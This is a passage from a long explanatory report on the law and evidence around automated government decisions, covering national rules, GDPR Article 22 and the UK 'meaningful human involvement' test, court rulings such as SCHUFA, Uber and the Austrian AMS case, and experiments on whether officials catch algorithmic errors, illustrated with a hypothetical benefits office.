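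In August 2026 the head of the department, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations would remain paused until about the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process and compensation for people harmed by unlawful cancellations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* records a decision on 19 October 2026 to resume some other parts of the scheme.

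### Where legislatures draw the line

Germany has the clearest general rule. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. The Council of Europe's handbook similarly advises against fully automating discretionary powers. But section 35a covers only full automation, so an authority can avoid its restrictions by having an official sign the decision. German benefits offices mostly follow a separate code of social procedure, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

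Swedish law is more permissive. Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision, with no exception for discretionary decisions. Authorities must still meet their other duties, so this permission doesn't establish that a computer can decide a particular kind of case properly.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, come closest to what the invented office needs. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case requires individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The official could therefore decide about the hardship and leave the rest to the software. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the applicable law, so a learned model cannot make the decision. Finland also bars authorities from automating their responses to requests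 to correct a decision.

*Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) reports that Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 confines AI to a supporting role in public authorities' decisions and leaves a person solely responsible for them. It also requires authorities to make their use of AI traceable and to inform people about how it works. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had accepted the use of algorithms in principle but annulled an automated assignment of teachers to schools because the authorities had neither published the criteria nor provided meaningful human supervision.

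Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions. Its best-known failure in automated decision-making was Robodebt, a scheme that calculated benefit debts by averaging people's annual income, although the law required their actual income for each fortnight. *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (Huggins, 2025) reports that redress has exceeded A$2.4 billion, including cancelled and repaid debts. A royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework in 2023, and the government consulted the public in late 2024 and early 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing that framework in July 2026.

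Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September without waiting for the result. The bill would create a mandatory framework. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), the framework includes human oversight and rights of review. A narrower transparency duty under Australian privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026.

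The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, added public sector automated decision-making to its programme of reform in September 2025. In a lecture two months later, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, examined where judicial review is and is not yet suited to such decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) notes that automation is widespread in British government, but people have brought very few legal challenges in the past ten years. English advice on delegation and fettering therefore still relies heavily on cases about other subjects, such as gravel, films and gas cylinders.

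### The case for automated decisions

Some scholars think the law needs far less protection from machines than these rules imply. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), argue that American agencies can use learned models within existing constitutional and administrative law, and not only for simple calculations. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), automated regulation might be essential for overseeing automated private activity such as high-speed securities trading.

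On delegation, they point out that American law lets Congress give an agency power if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Developers of a learned model have to be more exact, because they must state mathematically what it should predict or optimise. Officials choose this goal and decide whether to use the result, so the model resembles a measuring instrument more than a rival decision-maker. American courts judge whether a procedure is fair by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. A system that makes fewer mistakes than a hurried official and costs less should do well on that test.

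In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers whether accuracy, participation and reason-giving, individual treatment or harm to others could justify a general right to a human decision, and concludes that none of them does. People can be inaccurate and opaque too. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a person could enforce in court. A system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that among claimants given a 0.8 probability of having been overpaid, about 80 per cent were. On this view, testing the system helps a claimant more than having an official sign whatever it produces.

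This argument is persuasive for the fixed income limit. An auditor can compare the software's findings with payslips and show whether it makes fewer errors than officials do. If it does, insisting on a human decision would cost money and might wrongly leave more claimants without income. The office would still need to correct the remaining errors, because accuracy in other cases does not help a claimant wrongly found to have been overpaid.

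The hardship clause is different because there is no independent record of which hardships were special. Developers could train a model on officials' past decisions, but its measured accuracy would show only how well it reproduced those decisions, including their prejudices. A model might still help officials find similar cases, but it could not show that the office had considered a kind of hardship nobody had raised before. Coglianese and Lehr's argument does not remove this difficulty where a statute requires individual consideration. Huq mainly asks which rights the law should recognise, not what an existing statute requires.

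A legislature that finds individual consideration too expensive can replace the hardship clause with a list of exact exceptions, such as an eviction notice or a stay in hospital. Software could then apply the law in full, and claimants would know what they had to prove. A claimant whose hardship is not on the list would lose her benefit, but the legislature would have made that choice in public, rather than an office making it when designing its software.

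## Telling meaningful involvement from token involvement: the legal tests

The most detailed tests of whether an official took a real part in a decision come from data protection law. Because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an authority may try to avoid it by adding a person. In the invented benefits office, Article 22 covers all 1,000 decisions a month unless the signature counts as human involvement.

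Claimants will struggle to find out whether human involvement was meaningful or token. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation that considers itself outside Article 22 may not tell people about the automation. If nobody complains, the regulator is unlikely to notice either.

### Article 22 and the plans to change it

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although it is worded as a right, Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, treats it as a general prohibition, so an office can breach it even if no claimant objects. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22(1) covers the invented office's decisions depends on whether they rest "solely" on automated processing.

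Article 22(2) makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A public authority will usually need the third exception, and the authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) adds restrictions for sensitive data, such as health data.

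Dutch law largely lifts the prohibition for public authorities, except for decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict things such as someone's reliability or economic situation. But it leaves the safeguards to each authority. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the government in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that this is not enough. A Dutch public authority may automate a decision only if other legislation supplies the safeguards. The general statute on administrative law often does, if the authority applies it properly.

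An office therefore owes the claimant specific safeguards if it automates openly, but only the general duties of data protection and administrative law if it successfully relies on an official's signature to show human involvement.

The wording of Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments were still negotiating in February 2026, when they received the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the file as assigned to two committees.

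The Digital Omnibus package contains separate proposals on the GDPR and the AI Act, so reports that the EU has adopted "the Digital Omnibus" can be misleading. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to the AI Act proposal, which mainly postpones duties for high-risk systems, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*. Article 22 of the GDPR keeps its original wording until the GDPR proposal becomes law.

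### What European regulators look for

The GDPR does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board, interpreted the word in guidelines last revised in February 2018. In its view, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The "token gesture" test that Wolswinkel reported comes from these guidelines. It requires the human reviewer to have authority and competence, and to consider all the relevant data.

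An official who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a recommendation lacks authority. An official who sees only a risk score, however competent, cannot consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also cover what people do in practice. Levitina explains that a decision still falls under Article 22 if someone applies automated profiles without substantially influencing the result.

This test does not mention time or working conditions, which were Wagner's main concern in his 2019 article on quasi-automation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, quotes his description of social media moderators. They have some formal authority because they can decide whether a post stays up, but they typically get a few seconds for each post, they are badly paid, and few have legal or technical qualifications.

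His cases of border guards, drivers and moderators suggest four things to check: how long people have, whether they are qualified, whether they can depart from the system's output, and whether they are blamed for results they could not change. These criteria are harder to satisfy on paper than the Working Party's, because one sentence in a job description can give officials authority but cannot give them more time.

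The Dutch authority combined both approaches. Its draft covers the person, the technology, the process and governance, and the final version of July 2025 kept these four headings. The document is a tool for organisations, not a binding definition, and the authority warns against using it as a checklist because context matters.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the reviewer may need information that the software never had. A fraud system might flag an exceptionally high amount that is only the result of a misplaced comma, or an address field left empty because the claimant's address is secret for her protection. If the reviewer is not free to decide what other information is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

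The authority also looks at whether people can use their powers in practice. In one of its examples, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. In Poland, employment advisers had authority in the Working Party's sense, but they rarely went against an algorithm's results because they feared punishment for mistakes. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change they made to the algorithm's data.

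Limiting an official's options can also weaken their involvement. The authority regards a decision as more automated if the software allows only a yes or no answer where officials used to find tailored solutions. For example, an official who can only click "stop" or "do not stop" cannot reduce a payment, even where the statute allows it.

The Dutch authority sets no minimum time per case, because minor decisions need less time than serious ones. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final guidance does not answer the preliminary questions of when an outcome is a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly.

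### The British definition

The United Kingdom has put the test into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

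The Act also changes the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, data protection law has generally allowed a British benefits office to stop a payment automatically if it informs the claimant and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. If the office uses health data to decide automatically on a disability benefit, it needs the claimant's explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

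The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human a chance to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an official could have intervened, even if the official never looked at the case. Because Parliament used different words for everyone else, a benefits office will find it hard to argue that the chance to intervene is enough to count as meaningful involvement.

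Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether human involvement in certain kinds of cases is meaningful. A government could use this power to settle a disputed case either way.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains the new test in a draft published in March, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

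- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, distinguishes this review from the human intervention that people may request after an automated decision. An organisation cannot count that later intervention as involvement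 in the original decision.

The ICO's test can be easy to pass when the facts are simple. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and the human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

The ICO closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), the previous guidance stays in place until the new version is final. The new version meets a practical need, as the ICO cites evidence in a draft impact assessment from May that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

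### SCHUFA: looking at the results

Regulators can describe good human oversight in advance, but courts have to decide whether a particular organisation's evidence of it is good enough. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the credit scores of a German company, SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the company gave only a general outline and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

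The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The important evidence was that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving OQ without protection.

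The court did not need to examine what bank employees read or how long they took. This makes SCHUFA useful to claimants, who may be able to obtain statistics but will rarely see an official at work. It also makes the ruling hard to apply elsewhere, and the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Palmiotto considers SCHUFA a clear case because the facts showed that the bank had no real discretion, and expects more difficulty in other fields.

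The most direct lesson for public authorities is that if a separate agency scored claimants and the benefits office almost always stopped payments to those with high scores, the agency could not defend itself by saying that the office decides. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed in June that an automated result can have a sufficiently serious effect if it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision.

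When the same office produces the score and signs the decision, it cannot shift responsibility to another organisation. The question is then whether the official contributed anything to the decision, and the next two disputes are more helpful in answering it.

### Uber and Ola: who has to prove it

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud that its software had detected. Uber said that specialist employees had examined the signals before it closed the accounts, and a lower court had accepted this explanation.

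The court of appeal considered the human part of the process little more than symbolic. Uber had provided too little evidence of what its employees had done and how qualified they were, and had not heard the drivers in person. The court did not have to find that nobody had opened the files. It was enough that Uber could not show that its employees' work had affected the decisions.

Both companies also used automated processes that affected how much work drivers received and therefore what they earned. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draws on the rulings to explain when an effect is significant. A series of small decisions can be significant if each affects a driver's income. A serious accusation can also be significant if it might lead to a report to the taxi regulator or the loss of a licence.

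To satisfy this court, the hypothetical office would need to show which documents the official opened for the claimant who shares a name with someone else, and why the official accepted the income figure. Producing 1,000 signatures would not be enough. An office that keeps no records of this review may lose even if its official worked carefully.

### The Austrian job centres: looking at the instructions

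The Austrian public employment service, AMS, at first won a similar dispute. From 2016 it developed a statistical model called AMAS to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, and it planned to make its advisers use the model from January 2021. The data protection authority prohibited this in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition, but in December 2023 the highest administrative court overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

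The higher court ruled two weeks after SCHUFA and followed the same approach. The calculation could itself be an automated decision if the calculated chances in fact determined what the advisers did, even though AMS described the model as support for them.

According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court found on 1 September 2025 that AMAS did not breach the GDPR, because advisers kept full authority over their decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023) describes AMS's instructions to advisers, who had to discuss with job seekers their wishes, their careers, the reasons for their unemployment and their chances on the labour market. These conversations gave advisers information that the model lacked. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also cites the litigation for the principle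 that organisations must train and instruct staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that by the time AMS won, it had already had to delete all the data and the project was over. There was no long record of routine use to compare with the instructions. The case shows that a court may accept well-designed involvement, but it does not show that busy advisers would have followed the design.

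### When software filters the cases first

An official can consider every file properly but see only the files the software has sent them. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed this problem in a 2021 article, *Is That Your Final Decision?* A process may involve people adequately in some cases and not at all in others. An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before a person makes the final decision.

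Palmiotto gives the example of a tool that the British Home Office used for visa applications from 2015 to 2020. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those with a higher rating more closely. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. This was formally right, since an official decided each one, but the rating influenced how hard that official looked for a reason to refuse. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on it.

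Some filters automate only favourable decisions. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing, and a national official decides if they find something. Norway does much the same with some residence and citizenship applications. Palmiotto, following Veale and Binns, argues that Article 22 covers favourable decisions too. Unlike the EU's parallel rules for law enforcement, Article 22 does not describe the legal effects as "adverse".

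The Dutch tax administration uses software to choose which tax returns an official checks by hand. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this selection itself a decision based on profiling, separate from the tax assessment that follows. If the software labels 1 per cent of people high-risk, it has also profiled the other 99 per cent and labelled them low-risk.

This does not make every filter unlawful. The authority thinks that an ordinary check does not normally affect people significantly, even though it takes extra time and effort and is more likely to uncover a mistake. That changes if the software repeatedly selects the same person, or if the administration automatically stores the risk label or shares it for other purposes. These effects then need a specific basis in law. An official's careful work on the tax return cannot undo them, because they arise from the selection itself.

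In a response, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, says the Dutch data protection authority criticised it because, among other things, meaningful human involvement did not always follow a risk selection or could not yet be demonstrated. In August 2025 the authority sent a letter about a plan to correct this (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). One condition was that a risk selection may have significant consequences for a person only after meaningful human involvement.

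The timing of a suspension therefore matters in the invented office. If the software suspends a payment as soon as it selects a claimant, she loses her income before the official opens the file. Even if the official later makes a good decision about ending the benefit, no person took part in the decision to suspend it.

### A checklist, and three versions of the benefits office

Suppose the office can organise its 1,000 monthly recommendations in three ways, under the statute with the hardship clause:

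- **Signing.** One official signs all 1,000 decisions, with at most nine minutes for each. The official sees the risk score and a draft letter, and needs a supervisor's permission to reject a recommendation.
- **Full review.** Five trained officials have 45 minutes per case. They read the file, can contact the claimant, and may stop, reduce or continue the payment.
- **Sorting.** The software labels 800 cases "clear" and 200 "doubtful". One trained official spends 45 minutes on each doubtful case, with the same powers as in the full review. The 800 other letters go out under the official's name without anyone opening the files.

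The questions in this table combine the regulators' criteria, Wagner's concerns and the evidence on which the courts relied.

| Question | Signing | Full review | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person consider each case before the decision takes effect? | A signature does not prove it. | Yes. | Only in 200 cases. |
| Can this person change the outcome without special permission or fear of punishment? | No. | Yes. | In the 200 cases. |
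| Do they have enough time and training? | There is no time to write to a claimant and wait for an answer. | Probably. | In the 200 cases. |
| Can they use relevant information that the software lacks? | No. | Yes, from the file and the claimant. | In the 200 cases. |
| Do they broadly understand how the system reached its output? | A bare score does not explain it. | Yes, if the training covers it. | In the 200 cases, if the training covers it. |
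| Has an earlier automated step already had a significant effect? | Only if payments stop before the signature. | Only if payments stop before the review. | Yes, the label "clear" settles 800 cases. |
| Can the office prove all this for a particular claimant? | It has only the signature. | Yes, if officials record what they considered. | In the 200 cases, if the official keeps such a record. |

The signing office fails every test, and Article 22 applies to all 1,000 decisions. The sorting office has made 800 solely automated decisions and 200 partly automated ones. Its good work on the doubtful cases does not justify the others. It might lawfully automate the 800 if a statute permits this and provides safeguards, but it would still have to deal with the hardship clause.

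Even the full review could be challenged if officials approve almost every recommendation. Suppose the five officials approve 990 of the 1,000. Under the Working Party's test, their involvement is meaningful, because they had the authority, competence and information to decide otherwise. A claimant could reply that a recommendation leads to the loss of a benefit "in almost all cases", just as a low SCHUFA score led to the loss of a loan. The office's best answer would be records showing that officials investigated the 990 cases and found the recommendations correct. Such records would show that the officials agreed because of the facts and not out of deference. SCHUFA does not settle whether this answer is sufficient, since the bank in that case had no comparable evidence.

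The regulators also differ about what the official must look at. The ICO's draft refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. An official who checks the tax register and finds the same salary that the software found could satisfy that wording. The Dutch authority expects the official to be able to consider further information, such as the claimant's explanation that the salary belongs to someone else with the same name. The Dutch reading is safer for a public authority, because administrative law requires it to hear the claimant anyway.

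An official who ignores the score and decides entirely from the file may know nothing about the software and so fail to meet the ICO's criterion on training, even though the decision is clearly a human one. The Dutch draft is more sensible here. Under it, someone who does not understand the algorithm would essentially have to assess the whole case again, which takes longer but should count as meaningful involvement.

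The regulators may disagree even about the simplest system, which stops a benefit when income exceeds a fixed limit. The ICO says that software does not make a decision if it only applies a rule set by a person. Its example is a shop's payment system that accepts some cards and rejects others. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that a system makes a decision whenever its choice has consequences for an individual, and it includes tax assessments that a computer calculates under fixed rules. A Dutch claimant could therefore rely on Article 22, whereas a British office might argue that the new safeguards do not apply because the legislature decided a claimant's case when it set the limit. That argument is weak where the software also has to establish the claimant's income, because a mistake about whose salary is in the register is not part of any rule the legislature made.

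## Whether officials catch the system's errors: the evidence

The legal tests assume that an official with enough time, training and authority will notice when a recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption, usually by looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so no single estimate applies to every office.

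The override rate is the share of all the system's recommendations that officials change, while the catch rate is the share of its wrong recommendations that they change. Any authority that stores its decisions can count overrides, but calculating a catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors or worked out the right answers themselves.

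### Caseworkers with a wrong suggestion

The experiment closest to the invented benefits office took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The caseworkers averaged about four years' experience. They worked for nonprofits that help people apply, so they did not decide on applications themselves.

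A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question, and the researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Some caseworkers saw suggestions that were right only 53 per cent of the time, while others saw only correct ones.

Caseworkers answered 49 per cent of these deliberately difficult questions correctly on their own and 70 per cent with a chatbot, but wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38 per cent correctly, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. The drop was greatest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group had answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds. Ignorance of the rules cannot explain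 this, since most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without a suggestion.

Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, whatever the quality, so they rejected good advice too. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Telling them to be more sceptical would have made this worse, because they had no way to tell which suggestions to doubt.

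The study's design partly explains why. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools, and participants answered half of the questions in less than 40 seconds each. About 37 per cent failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept these participants in the main analysis because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention in real life.

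An older experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had a more hopeful result. Recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. Dell'Acqua suggests that people and software may sometimes perform best together when the software is worse, because people stay attentive. If so, an office that buys a more accurate system cannot assume that its officials will keep checking as carefully.

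### Recommendations that quote the file

A 2026 experiment on debt cases suggests that people do better when they can check a recommendation against the evidence. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can issue a default judgment for the creditor. At the Los Angeles Superior Court, staff attorneys have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

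Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements that the audit covered, although six had serious defects. These attorneys had no AI recommendation to defer to, so haste can evidently produce something close to rubber-stamping even without software. The official in the invented office has only five minutes more than they had.

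The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked alone. The other had a language-model assistant that recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the file. On average across the requirements, the students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, and they took about a quarter less time.

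The assistant's error rate ranged from about 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the requirement. Students caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that the unaided students had judged correctly. The gains were largest where the answer, such as the date of the last payment, was hidden in a long file. Students can check a quoted date much faster than they can find it themselves.

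The cases contained few defects, which limits what the experiment can show about catching them. Both groups missed half of the six cases in which the creditor had not proved it owned the debt. The students with the assistant found 12 of 19 defects concerning the debtor's address, one fewer than the unaided students. Both groups also had a checklist and more time than the court's own staff.

Quotations help an official notice when the software has misread the file, but not when the file itself is wrong. For the claimant with a namesake, an accurate quotation from the tax register might even make the official more confident about stopping her benefit.

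Software can also help without recommending anything. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants reporting illegal online content had to choose the legal provision that applied. Conventional assistance proposes an answer and explains it, whereas "evaluative" assistance sets out evidence for and against possible answers. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times higher with evaluative assistance. That would raise a 20 per cent chance of choosing correctly to about 73 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 28 times, but even the lower end is a large effect.

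The kind of error mattered nearly as much. The odds of a correct answer were about ten times higher when the AI's error was out of scope than when it was a near miss. Officials would probably notice a letter citing a fishing regulation in a benefits case, but might overlook one citing the neighbouring paragraph of the right statute.

### A trial with benefits officials

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Colorado's labour department. Eight officials who decide benefit claims worked on 200 old unemployment claims, with and without a language model in alternate weeks. The model drafted follow-up questions to the claimant or the former employer, such as why someone had resigned. The department's quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing whether the officials had used the model.

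The officials saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no overall difference in quality, although all eight officials called the tool useful. Every official found it important to edit the drafts, and in complicated cases the editing used up the time the model had saved. An authority that introduces such a tool to save staff time may therefore have to choose between saving that time and having officials check the drafts.

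The trial did not count how many of the model's errors the officials caught. Its most useful result for judging oversight is that reviewers tended to prefer the drafts officials wrote without the model to the questionnaires the department had originally sent. They preferred the unaided drafts in 56 per cent of comparisons and the originals in only 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the participants may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they were in a trial. Each of these would also make officials in other experiments look more careful than officials on an ordinary working day.

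### When the recommendation discriminates

Some errors follow a pattern that no single case reveals, as when software marks women down. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct for such patterns. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

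In the summer of 2023, each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at arithmetic or had paid back more money in an earlier experiment. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

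Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. This weak influence still changed the results. Participants who decided alone favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

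Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because most participants would have earned more by following the models. That fairly describes the individual choices, but officials can reject many recommendations and still pass on the software's bias in the rest. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

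The participants were not public officials, and they could not open a file or speak to an applicant. In later interviews with 13 of them, they said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

In earlier experiments, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc distinguished automation bias from selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants in the Netherlands assessed teachers and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

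In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source of the prediction made no significant difference. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

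These results don't necessarily contradict the Los Angeles experiment, because the two teams made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. Gosciak and colleagues compared people who had a wrong suggestion with people who had none. Someone who defers equally to experts and machines shows no automation bias by the Dutch measure, yet will still approve the machine's mistakes. The second comparison is more relevant to a claimant who has lost her benefit.

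### What override rates can show

Outside the laboratory, researchers and journalists have mostly had to rely on override rates. Three older European examples are often cited:

- **Poland.** From 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that staff changed the result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.
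- **Catalonia.** RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that officials disagreed with it in 3.2 per cent of cases.
- **Spain.** The police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer another attack. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it.

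These figures alone do not prove rubber-stamping. The table shows why, using three officials in the invented office who each receive 1,000 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations changed | Wrong ones among those changed | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful official, good software | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 100% |
| Hasty official, poor software | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 10% |
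| Official who overrides at random | 200 | 300 | 60 | 30% | 30% |

The careful official catches every error and the hasty one misses nine out of ten, but they have the same override rate. The official who overrides at random looks the most independent, yet leaves 140 errors in place and turns 240 correct recommendations into wrong decisions, so 380 claimants get the wrong result instead of 200.

A low override rate cannot be interpreted without knowing how often the system is wrong or how the officials work. There is some evidence of how officials work in Poland, where the advisers' fear of punishment makes deference a likely explanation. The Catalan and Spanish percentages alone do not show whether officials examined the cases and agreed.

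### Judges who override often

American bail judges, by contrast, frequently reject software recommendations. When they decide whether to release someone before trial, they often have a recommendation from software that estimates the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether rejecting these recommendations improved judges' decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region.

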